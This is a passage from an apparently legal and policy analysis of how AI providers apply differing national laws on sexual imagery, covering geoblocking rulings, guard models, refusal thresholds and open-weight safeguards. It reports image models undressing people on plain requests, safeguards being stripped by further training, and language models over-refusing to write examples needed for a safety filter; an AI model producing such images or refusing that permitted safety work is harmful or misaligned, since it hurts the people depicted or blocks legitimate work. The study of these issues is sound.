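The Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* nine days later. An Austrian politician had won an order against a post that insulted her, and Facebook had blocked the post only in Austria. The court held that EU law on hosting services does not stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The court did not say in either ruling that a worldwide order is normally right. It left the choice largely to national courts, which suits a claimant who can point to one specific item.

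An Australian judge took a narrower view in *eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp* (2024). The regulator had told X to remove videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church, and X blocked them for users in Australia. The regulator objected that people in Australia whose connections appeared to come from abroad could still reach them. The statute required "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, but Justice Kennett held that this did not include removing it worldwide, since an Australian official would then be deciding what people in every other country could see. He declined to extend a temporary order against X, and the regulator dropped the case the following month.

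That reasoning is persuasive for news footage, which may be legal and worth showing in other countries. It is less persuasive for an intimate image of a private person, which has little public value anywhere. In 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took a stricter view and ordered X to pay C$100,000 over an intimate image that X had blocked only for viewers in Canada. X challenged the decision in court.

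None of these disputes concerned a request to an AI model. The strongest objection to worldwide removal is that it takes material away from readers abroad. That objection is weaker against a refusal, because the image does not exist yet, but one country's ban could still stop lawful work in another. The rulings also limit only what a state can compel. A provider can still choose to refuse everywhere, as Yahoo did with its auctions and X said it would with edited photographs.

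A court that followed *Glawischnig-Piesczek* might order a provider to stop generating sexual images of a named person for users in every country. The provider could block the person's name fairly easily. Recognising their face in an image uploaded by someone else would be harder, and would require the provider to keep a record of it.

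## Writing country rules into a model

After a provider estimates which country a user is in, its system still has to apply that country's rule. Suppose South Korea passes its bill on fictional people, and then a user in Seoul and a user in Toronto ask the same service for a realistic sexual image of an adult who doesn't exist. The provider wants to refuse the user in Seoul and serve the one in Toronto. It can build that difference into several parts of the system, or treat both users alike.

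### Four designs

The simplest design is one worldwide policy set to the strictest law. Lawyers find the strictest rule for each kind of request, and engineers train the model and set its classifiers to match. The system needs only the request as input, and both users get a refusal. TSPA's *Regional Considerations*, a guide from a professional association for people who work on platform safety, reports that large platforms often take this approach when the strictest rule in a major market is uncontroversial elsewhere. For example, many bar children under 13 worldwide because of American and European privacy laws.

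A wrong location can't make this design fail, but the design refuses many lawful requests. It may be stricter than any real legal system, because no country has the strictest law on everything. A policy that combined South Korea's age limit of 19, England's rule on underwear, Australia's on headscarves and Indonesia's ban on erotic writing would be stricter than the law in any of the four countries.

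A provider can instead train the model only on the refusals that apply everywhere and handle country rules separately. When a request arrives, an ordinary program estimates the user's country, looks it up in a table of rules and changes the system's settings, for instance by lowering a classifier's threshold or switching off a function. The user in Seoul is then refused the image that the user in Toronto gets. This design fails if the location is wrong, the table is out of date, or the settings are too crude for the legal test. For example, a switch that turns off all sexual images of adults can't apply a test that depends on whether a viewer would mistake a figure for a real person.

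Written policies can express that kind of test. In a run-time design, the program that estimates the country places that country's policy ahead of the user's request. The model, or a separate guard model that checks requests and outputs, reads the policy and decides. Ideally it also returns the rule it applied. Lawyers can change the system's behaviour by editing the policy, but the model may overlook a clause, misapply an exception or fall back on what it learned in training.

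The last design uses a separate model or classifier for each market. The program sends the user in Seoul to a Korean version, whose training includes the Korean rule. Every version needs its own training data, tests and updates, so small markets will probably get worse versions. A location error also has wider effects, because it subjects the user to all of another market's rules.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would train an existing model further, because building a new one would cost too much, and the Emirati government would use it. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer the global ChatGPT in the country, adapted where Emirati law prohibits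 certain content. A model made for one country can therefore reflect its government's political views as well as its criminal law.

| Design | Inputs | Output | What must change when a law changes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide policy | Request | Same answer everywhere | Model or classifiers for all users | Refuses lawful requests |
| Common minimum plus country rules | Request, location, rule table | Answer or local refusal | One entry in the table | Wrong location or crude settings |
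| Policy text at run time | Request, location, written policy | Verdict, ideally naming the rule | One page of text | Model misreads the policy |
| Separate models per market | Request, location | That market's answer | One market's model or classifier | High cost and uneven quality |

### Can a model follow a policy it is given?

Early experiments with the run-time design went badly, although it looks the most attractive in theory. In *SafeWorld* (2024), Yin, Qiu and colleagues tested whether chatbots took account of local laws and customs. They had GPT-4-turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, write 100 guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, and added variants for regions and ethnic groups. Other AI tools and human annotators checked the results, leaving 6,652 public policies and 7,447 cultural norms.

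The researchers built 2,775 test questions from this collection. Each called for one of four responses: pointing out the local rule that the user's plan would break, covering several countries where the plan could cause trouble, declining to answer, or helping. GPT-4-turbo chose the right type 28.4 percent of the time; random guessing would have scored 25 percent.

The researchers then put the correct guidelines in the prompt. GPT-4-turbo cited the relevant rules more accurately, but its score for choosing the right type of response (warning, refusing or helping) slipped to 26.7 percent.

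Training worked much better. The researchers trained a small open model on 45,746 pairs of good and bad answers, using a method that makes the good answer in each pair more likely. In 26,382 of the pairs, the bad answer relied on the right rule but gave the wrong type of response, for instance helping without a warning. In the rest, it gave the right type of response but cited a wrong rule. The trained model chose the right type of response 73.1 percent of the time. Raters from nine countries also preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

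The exact scores are less reliable because GPT-4-turbo both wrote the guidelines and graded the responses. The questions covered topics such as flying drones and buying cannabis, and a one-line guideline is far simpler than a sexual offence with six elements. Still, the difference between prompting and training is large.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to obey whatever written policy, or "safety config", they received. One config, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, barred alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, a model that had the config and a few examples in its prompt wrote about beer and wine, while the specially trained model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

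Prompting also failed to improve GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its score on the paper's measure of controllability fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when the researchers prompted it to follow the configs, and to 0.222 when they added five examples.

Other developers use a separate guard model to apply the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes that labels text according to a policy supplied with the text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the much larger GPT-5-thinking and 52.2 percent for OpenAI's internal tool.

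Those scores understate how well a guard would do under a country rule, which usually requires it to apply only one country's policy. A classifier that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only about 47 percent of the time.

gpt-oss-safeguard has other limits that matter more here. It handles only text, so it can check a request for an image but not the image itself. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI's own solution is to let small, fast classifiers choose which content the slower tool examines.

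*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the best 2026 test of how well models apply written policies. It has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which average about 20 rules each, and the model must name every rule that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, gave the exact list in 54.0 percent of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3 percent when some rules created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9 percent when the policy also used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

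A refusal needs less than this, because a system can correctly refuse a request even if it misses one of the three rules the request breaks. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The drop between the first two levels is still a reason for caution, because criminal offences, such as England's creation offence, often have exceptions and conditions.

Small specialised guards do well on simpler yes-or-no verdicts. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on policies of 1 to 100 rules, including cases where the same behaviour breaks one policy but not another. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 89.3 percent accuracy on their own test and 71.8 percent on DynaBench, an existing test. The DynaBench result is probably the better guide to how such a guard would handle policies written by others.

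*SingGuard* (2026) gives a reason for training on such contrasts. A guard trained on fixed categories learns to link certain content with certain labels, so a new policy in its prompt may not change its verdict. *SingGuard* therefore recalculates the correct label for each item under every policy paired with it. Most of the laws compared here concern pictures, so guards need to handle images too. SingGuard can process both images and text, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains an image classifier in a similar way. *LPG* (2026) reduces computation by compressing the guard's reasoning so that it doesn't have to write out a long explanation.

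A page of criminal law might also make a model more cautious about requests that the page doesn't prohibit. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt began with an unverifiable claim of authority, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. This evidence is indirect, because a claim about the user's profession is different from a country's rule.

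These results favour short run-time policies with as few exceptions as possible. Lawyers and ordinary software can settle anything that doesn't require judgement. For example, software can check the date to determine whether South Korea's 90-day ban on election deepfakes is in force, so the model only has to decide whether the request is for realistic campaign material.

Software, rather than the model, should also choose which country's rules apply. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer a user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong while giving a fluent, plausible answer. A model that chose the country itself might apply Korean law to a Korean speaker who lives in Toronto.

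### What the laboratories fix everywhere

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks its rules by who can change them. Root rules are fixed for everyone, and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override them. OpenAI can vary system rules, which are one level lower, for a particular product or group of users, but its business customers and users can't change them.

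The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule. It covers fiction and text as well as images, which makes it stricter than the law in most of the countries compared here. Erotica falls under a system rule. The October 2025 text barred models from producing it except in contexts such as art or science, though OpenAI was exploring ways to offer it to adults while keeping a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes.

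Compliance with local law is a system rule too. What the law requires may depend on where the user and the business customer are. If local law requires the model to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in every affected response what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 and list no change to this clause.

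OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that localisation can change a model's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also promises in the post that localisation won't override the Spec's binding rules, but the Spec makes an exception for legal compliance. That exception makes a country rule possible, but a government could also use it to restrict political speech. Albergotti gives the example of a user who asks about gay rights and is told that the request violates local law.

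The Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints that no customer or user can lift, including a ban on generating CSAM. Business customers can expand or restrict many other behaviours within limits Anthropic sets. Its usage policy of September 2025 also bans sexually explicit content and defines a child as anyone under 18, regardless of jurisdiction. That age limit is simple to apply, but South Korea's is a year higher.

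Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans CSAM, NCII and content made for pornography or sexual gratification. It allows exceptions for purposes such as education and art. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy is looser. It bans sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically, and otherwise mainly requires users to obey the law.

A company that bans pornography worldwide hardly needs a country rule for sexual images of invented adults, because the ban already covers them. The problem mainly affects companies that allow adult content, as xAI does and OpenAI has considered doing.

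### When the location is uncertain

A provider that uses country rules needs a way to decide what to do when a user's billing address and network address point to different countries. A simple rule from decision theory is to weight the severity of each possible mistake by its probability.

Let p be the probability that the request is unlawful where the user is. Let Ch be the cost of wrongly complying with an unlawful request, and Cr the cost of wrongly refusing a lawful one. Complying has an expected cost of p × Ch, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cr. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

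p > Cr / (Cr + Ch).

Suppose that wrongful compliance is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, so that Cr = 1 and Ch = 9. The threshold for refusing is then 1/10, or 10 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the user is somewhere the request is unlawful, complying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the provider should refuse. The values of Cr and Ch are invented, and a real provider would have to set its own for each kind of request.

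Refusing in this example still causes an average loss of 0.8, because four out of five requests are lawful. A perfectly reliable location check would remove that loss, so it would be worth doing if it caused less than 0.8 in delay, expense and lost privacy. A provider should therefore consider asking the user to confirm their country before refusing, at least if it can verify the answer.

The same rule can handle doubts about the law. If there is a 20 percent chance that the user is in a certain country and a 40 percent chance that its courts would find the request unlawful, p is 8 percent. That is below the threshold, so the provider should comply with the request.

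Developers can set a threshold without meaning to through the way they score their models. *Controllable Safety Alignment* adds points for a helpful answer if the policy allows it, subtracts the same number if the policy forbids it, and gives a refusal zero. This is equivalent to setting Cr equal to Ch, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. A model tuned to that score would comply in the example above, where the provider's own values for Cr and Ch call for a refusal.

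The rule also has a serious gap, because it treats compliance as harmless wherever the request is lawful. A sexual deepfake hurts the person it shows even in a country that hasn't banned it. Including that harm, H, makes the expected cost of complying p × Ch + H. If H is larger than Cr, the provider should refuse even when p is zero. The user's location then no longer matters, so such requests belong in the common minimum.

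### Four requests in five legal systems

The table applies the laws described in earlier sections to a hosted AI service and lists requests only by legal category. "Unsettled" marks cells where a lawyer could reasonably argue either way.

| Request | South Korea | Japan | EU | England | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCII of a real adult, kept private | Unlawful to make | Unsettled: sending it may count as distributing obscene data | Provider needs safeguards; the user's liability varies by country | Unlawful to make | Unsettled: no federal offence, but Florida punishes making it and faces free-speech objections |
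| Realistic sexual image of an invented adult | No specific offence in making it; bill pending | Unsettled: same question about distribution, though masking may help | Outside the AI Act ban; national law may be stricter | Outside the creation offence; some pornography is banned regardless | Unsettled: depends on the obscenity test |
| Photorealistic CSAM with no real child | Unlawful | Unsettled: outside the child pornography statute, but sending it may break obscenity law | Unlawful; states may exempt some private images | Unlawful | Unlawful to make or send if obscene |
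| Written sexual fiction about an invented minor | Unsettled: outside the youth act, but sending it may break obscenity law | Unsettled: outside the statute, with a small obscenity risk if sending it is distribution | No EU duty to ban it; Germany punishes distributing some of it | Unsettled: owning it is lawful, but a chatbot's reply may count as publishing it | Unsettled: not CSAM, but sending it can break obscenity law |

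Nine of the 20 cells are unsettled. In six of them, the main question is whether a service distributes or publishes material when it sends it only to the person who asked for it. Lawmakers wrote these obscenity laws for publishers and shops, and none of the cases discussed so far applies them to a chatbot or image generator.

A worldwide policy based on the strictest law would refuse all four requests. It would refuse the written fiction mostly because of the law in Canada and Australia, which aren't in the table. A common minimum could cover NCII and photorealistic CSAM, since refusing them everywhere would block few legitimate uses. OpenAI's root rule also includes the written fiction in its common minimum, although none of the five legal systems clearly bans it.

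Country rules would therefore matter most for requests for sexual images of invented adults. The provider could mask these images in Japan, stop making them in South Korea if the bill passes, and allow them with some exceptions in England. Using five separate models would be an expensive way to handle differences in one row of the table.

The unsettled cells are also a problem for run-time policies. A guard model can't do much with a policy that an image "may be obscene", so the lawyers have to turn their doubts into an instruction, which they can do with the decision rule. If they estimated a 5 percent chance that a Japanese court would treat a masked image as obscene, the provider would allow the image, because 5 percent is below the 10 percent threshold used earlier.

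### Keeping the rules current

A provider that wrote this table on 1 January 2026 would have had to revise it at least three times by December, for England's creation offence, the *Anderegg* ruling and the EU ban. Every entry should therefore record the rule's legal status, its start date, the lawyer who approved it and the date of the next review. The provider can then enter a law that has passed but is not yet in force, and have the system apply it from its start date.

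AI can help monitor statutes, but it shouldn't make the final decision about what they mean. *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning across countries, bases its wrong answers on recurring errors such as confusing jurisdictions and swapping one country's rule for another's. *Place Matters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge of the law in one place is little evidence of its knowledge of the law elsewhere. For example, a model that summarises American law well might still get Korean law wrong.

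Someone also needs to approve a written policy before it takes effect. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, only authorised customers can submit a config, the model's provider reviews and edits it, and ordinary users can't change it. For country rules, the provider's legal team could write the policies and a separate safety team could check them.

Providers could use published policies instead of each writing their own. In March 2026 OpenAI published teen safety policies written as prompts that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. A regulator or an industry body could publish country rules in the same form, which would let outsiders check how a provider had interpreted the law.

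Each change calls for new tests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a commercial tool that turns a written policy into test requests and scores the responses. The study used 25 requests for each policy, which is too few to show that a safeguard is reliable, because a model that passed all 25 could still be failing about 12 percent of the time.

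Court records are another source of tests. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) built test requests from Chinese and American judgments, and its method would work in any country that publishes enough judgments. A provider should also send the same request under the old and new policies to check that the decision changes only where the law did. The legal limits on testing for CSAM still apply.

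Users will find errors that these tests miss. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guard that learns from occasional user reports without retraining. It stores lessons from the reports and relies on a broad lesson only when it has enough support. This could help with misclassified pictures, such as a medical image labelled as pornography. But a legal rule shouldn't change because many users dislike it, so reports about the rule itself should go to a lawyer.

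Logs let a provider show which rule applied to a given request. For each refusal, the log should record the estimated country, the signals behind that estimate, the version of the policy and the rule the system applied. Virginia is suing X over its description of a geoblock, and a company in that position could use such records to show what its system did on a particular day.

A guard model's written reasoning can't replace these records. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't match the policy it was given. The provider also shouldn't keep blocked images in the log without legal advice. Even without images, a record of who asked for sexual material and where they were is highly sensitive, so the provider should limit access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

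Finally, the provider has to tell users which rule it applied. OpenAI's promise to do this in each affected response is a good standard for all country rules. A useful notice would name the country and the type of content, and let the user correct the location. Without it, a user in Toronto whose location was wrongly identified as Seoul could not know that the refusal was a mistake.

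## Open-weight models: one release for every legal system

A hosted service can refuse a user in Seoul and serve one in Toronto because both requests go through the provider's computers. If the two users download an open-weight model, they run identical copies, and either can remove any filter or location check that came with the weights. A user who keeps the location check can still set it to report a different country.

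New laws don't change how already downloaded models behave. The image models on people's computers worked the same way after South Korea made possessing sexual deepfakes a crime in October 2024, and after England made creating them a crime in February 2026.

### What a provider can build in or attach

Capability removal means training a finished model further until it stops producing some category of output, such as nudity. Like data filtering and refusal training, it changes the weights, so its effects are the same in every country. A provider could publish a Korean version and a Canadian version, but someone in Seoul could still download the Canadian one.

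A single licence can follow the law of every country without being updated. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, banned any use that broke an applicable law. But such a clause restrains only people who choose to obey it or whom the provider can find and sue. It is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk 20 years in prison, as the defendant in *Anderegg* allegedly was.

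Some providers exclude whole regions from their licences. The licence for the Hunyuan image models from Tencent, a Chinese technology company, doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. This may help Tencent argue that it never offered the models there, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading them. A provider could also geoblock the download, but this is even weaker than geoblocking a hosted service, because one person who obtains the file can repost it for everyone else.

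In a staged release, the provider runs the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. This lets the provider learn how often ordinary requests produce prohibited images while it can still fix the faults.

### How long safeguards last

Most research on whether safeguards built into a model's weights survive further training concerns language models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two defences whose developers had reported strong resistance, and found that small changes in how the researchers ran the tests could make much of the protection disappear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release.

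Filtering the training data has given better results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained language models from scratch on what remained. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering didn't reduce their other abilities. However, they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

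That weakness matters more for images. A user who wants to make a fake nude of a colleague can upload a photograph of her, so the model doesn't need to have learned her face. Removing famous people's names from the training data protects celebrities against typed requests but does nothing for her. Filtering out nudity would help her more, but it can be unpopular. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained about the results, and within weeks the company relaxed the filter for the next version.

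These findings suggest that safeguards in the weights make misuse harder without preventing it. The added difficulty should still deter many people, such as the Korean teenagers who said they hadn't realised the offence was serious. But one person can do the technical work and share the result with others. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the variants targeted women.

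Many image models have little protection to remove. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) identified the nine models behind the leading image-editing demos on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. AI Forensics gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person. Seven complied. This shows that most of these models had no safeguard that stopped an ordinary request, though one attempt per model can't establish a failure rate.

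### How the law treats a release

*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish commentary on the new rules, points out that the AI Act exempts open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from the bans in Article 5. Alexandersson adds that someone who turns a general model into a finished undressing tool can fall under the ban, but that it is less clear whether someone who only distributes the weights does.

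The doubt arises because Article 5 bans certain AI "systems", while the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A file of weights on a download page is arguably not yet a system. But recital 12 of the European Union regulation mentions open-source releases when explaining which corrective measures are reasonable, which would make little sense if open releases always fell outside the ban. Many releases also include the code needed to run the model, which makes them look more like systems.

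If the ban does apply, the limit on "significant technical modification" determines which safeguards help the provider. Users need almost no skill to leave out a separate filter program, so a provider that relies on one is in a weak position. Undoing the effects of data filtering takes much more work. The EU test therefore favours safeguards in the weights, even though the recital also lists filters and guardrails that run outside them.

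Ready-made add-ons are a harder case. Many deepfake variants are LoRAs, small files that change how a large model behaves. Making a LoRA is a technical modification, but using somebody else's may take a few clicks. If a court considered only the user's effort, the provider of almost any popular open image model could be responsible for add-ons it had never seen. It seems more sensible to count the add-on maker's work and treat the combined model and add-on as that person's product.

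Koever takes the same view of people who remove a model's safeguards. The AI Act doesn't say so directly about banned systems. Article 25 explicitly provides for a new provider to replace the original one, but it concerns high-risk systems, which are a separate category. Still, Koever's reading fits the Act's general definition of a provider as whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name. Alexandersson also treats the maker of an undressing add-on as a provider.

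Making only a small change to a model is probably no defence under Article 5, which sets no minimum amount of compute for a modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model may become its provider, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A LoRA uses a tiny fraction of that, but the threshold concerns the duties on general-purpose models, not Article 5.

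Under Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a bare file of weights can count as a "thing", so the argument about models and systems does not arise. If someone adapted the file to create child abuse images, downloading it can be an offence even before the user makes any images.

The planned EU offence on AI systems adapted to produce CSAM could similarly cover people who adapt a model at home. The AI Act's ban on use probably doesn't cover them. The planned offence still needed formal adoption in early December, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines.

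The table applies the EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, and section 72, which had no start date as of late August.

| Release | EU ban | UK section 72 |
|---|---|---|
| General image model with safeguards that take real work to remove | Probably allowed | No offence |
| General image model that undresses people on a plain request | Banned if it counts as a system | No offence |
| Variant adapted to undress adults | Banned as a finished tool; unclear for a bare add-on | No offence, because it covers only child abuse images |
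| Variant adapted to make CSAM | Banned as a finished tool; unclear for a bare add-on | Offence to make, possess or supply |
| Site that stores models uploaded by users | Probably not the provider of those models | Exempt if it didn't know and removes the file promptly once it does |
| Site that runs users' models as web demos | Whoever built the demo is the likeliest provider; the site's role is unsettled | Storage exemption may not cover running an adapted model |

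The last two rows often describe the same company. Hugging Face, for example, stores model files and also runs small web applications, called Spaces, that its users build. A Space combines a model with an interface, so it is much easier to classify as a system than the weights alone. The host also controls a Space for as long as it runs, but can't control model files that people have already downloaded.

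### What the hosting sites have done

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, more than a year before the EU adopted its ban. Payment companies had put pressure on the site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's rule is much broader than any law on intimate images, because it also excludes models intended for harmless portraits or satire. But it is practical to enforce, because a host can usually tell that a file imitates a particular actress, while it can't tell how each person who downloads the file will use it.

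In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had since moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number *Deepfakes on Demand* counted, although the two counts may not cover the same files. The ban therefore moved part of the supply elsewhere, but it probably still did some good, since people can no longer find all those models in one well-known catalogue, next to examples of their output.

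The payment companies' pressure had an effect in every country at once, which no single legislature could have achieved. But it is a poor substitute for law, because payment companies don't have to publish their reasons or hear appeals, and they could just as easily push a site to remove lawful adult material.

Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act. The block reduced the site's legal risk in Britain, but it didn't affect models that people there had already downloaded or copies hosted elsewhere.

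Hugging Face's written rules are fairly strict. *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent a central principle, including people's consent to how their identities are represented. Users must also reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything, according to a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

The July 2026 audit by AI Forensics found little sign of these rules in practice. Only 3 percent of the audited Spaces showed any evidence of checking their output. According to a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, and none checked the prompts or uploaded images.

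AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to measure demand. It classed 73 percent of the requests it monitored as sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, or about three in five of all requests. It also found that 6.7 percent targeted a minor. The people who used these demos may not be typical of Hugging Face users, but the figures show that anyone who puts an image editor online without filters should foresee this kind of misuse.

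In August, AI Forensics added a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. If it works well at scale, a host could check demos before they go public instead of waiting for complaints. Checking stored weights would take more effort, because someone would have to load each model and run it. Testing for CSAM would also raise the legal problems described earlier.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, judges projects by their purpose instead. Its policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that are designed for making CSAM or NCII, or that encourage people to make it. GitHub considers each project in context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it. This approach works against a project advertised as an undressing tool, but it could allow a general image editor with no safeguards.

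### Who should answer for misuse

In *Addition to the AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's April position paper, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) warn against holding providers liable for every conceivable use of their products. They argue that the law should ban only systems that lack adequate safeguards, because nobody can guarantee that users will never get around one. If a third party builds on a model and removes its protections, they would hold that party liable and apply the ban to the new system. They also want lawmakers to consider further protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions.

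Koever describes the wider worry behind this position, that excessive liability could cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Those companies can afford lawyers and insurance, which a university group that publishes a model usually can't.

Shultz and colleagues take a victim-centred approach and want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They propose duties for web hosts, payment companies and other suppliers, backed by "failure to prevent" liability. British law already applies this kind of liability to bribery and fraud. A company is guilty if someone acting for it commits the offence, unless the company had proper procedures to prevent it.

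The person who strips out the safeguards is the right defendant under either approach, but is often impossible to find. Making the original developer pay instead would be unfair if the developer had taken reasonable care, and it wouldn't restore the safeguards in copies already in circulation. It might also lead some developers to publish anonymously. Exempting open releases completely would also be a mistake, because a company could then avoid the safeguard duty by publishing its model instead of hosting it.

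It is better to judge a developer on what it did before release and a host on what it does afterwards. Before release, a developer can filter its data and check that the model doesn't undress people in images when simply asked. AlgorithmWatch also asks providers to review their safeguards continuously and expand them where necessary. An open-weight developer can do that only for its next version, but a host can do it every day for the demos it runs. Seven models complied with AI Forensics' request, which suggests that even a modest duty on developers would make a considerable difference.

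AlgorithmWatch's paper also proposes that apps disclose the AI models they use, which would help victims. If regulators knew that most undressing apps relied on the same few models, they could ask those models' developers what they had tested and ask hosts to remove the variants involved.

### What belongs in the weights

Image models can't check consent or reliably tell a real adult from an invented one, so it is hard to make them block a common minimum of non-consensual intimate images and photorealistic child sexual abuse material. In practice, the developer of an open image editor has to choose between a model that can make a realistic nude of anyone and one that can't make realistic nudes at all.

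Removing realistic nudity is the better default for a general image editor. It also protects children, because the model has less nudity to combine with ordinary pictures of them. The drawback is over-refusal in every country, including those where a sexual image of an invented adult is lawful. This matters less than it would for a hosted service, because a business with a lawful purpose, such as medical imaging, can train the ability back in. That business then becomes responsible for the altered system and, unlike the original developer, can collect consent and find out where its users live. Abusers can retrain the model too, but they would have to do the work themselves or find a site that still hosts a retrained version.

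Language models can make finer distinctions, because they can learn to refuse requests that are described to them. For example, several large open-weight models refused to write the abusive requests needed to train NCII-Light-Guard, a filter for image-editing requests. This was evidence that their refusal training worked in ordinary use, but it was also over-refusal, since the examples were for a safeguard.

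Country-specific rules are better left to deployers. A company in Seoul that runs an open model can apply the Korean age limit of 19, and a company in Toronto can apply Canadian law, each with its own filters and written policies. The developer can make this easier by publishing recommended filters and a list of the model's known failures.

NCII-Light-Guard is one such filter. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, published under the account "hfmlsoc", describes it as a response to new rules in places such as the EU. The filter is small enough to add to a demo with almost no overhead. On a test set of 971 requests, 70 of them risky, it scored about 0.92 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. If its errors were split evenly, it missed about six risky requests and wrongly flagged about six harmless ones.

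The filter's developers expect different results on real requests. The filter processes only text, mainly in English, and its accuracy varies with the gender of the person described. A deployer in Seoul would need a Korean version and some way to check the uploaded photograph. The filter was downloaded only 28 times in the month shown on its page.

People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to apply country-specific rules, so they are subject only to the criminal law. In Seoul, Article 14-2 applies to a deepfake made on a laptop just as it does to one from a hosted service. But no provider will have refused the request or recorded it, and the police may never find out unless the image leaves the computer.

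## Do models already refuse differently by country?

Models refuse some requests more often in one country than in another, but the company behind the model seems to matter more than the user's location. Researchers have tested this by varying the user's apparent location, the language of the request and the country the request is about. A country rule like X's geoblock on Grok would show up only in tests that vary the user's location.

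### Location, language and provider

The largest study is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models, using samples from a set of 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They queried eight hosted models through VPNs so that the requests appeared to come from 12 countries. They ran the other models, and a downloaded copy of one hosted model, DeepSeek V3, on their own servers.

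A reply counted as "moderated" if the model refused outright, dodged the question, buried the answer in warnings or gave false information. This is much broader than refusal. For example, it included a reply in which Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society.

Location made little difference to the average moderation rate. Requests from Russia had the highest rate, 33.0 percent, compared with 29.8 percent overall. That gap may be misleading, because OpenAI and Google did not serve Russia. Its figure comes only from DeepSeek, Grok and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of all the models. The clearest national difference in the study was that some companies refused to serve whole countries. In Iran and Cuba, only DeepSeek answered.

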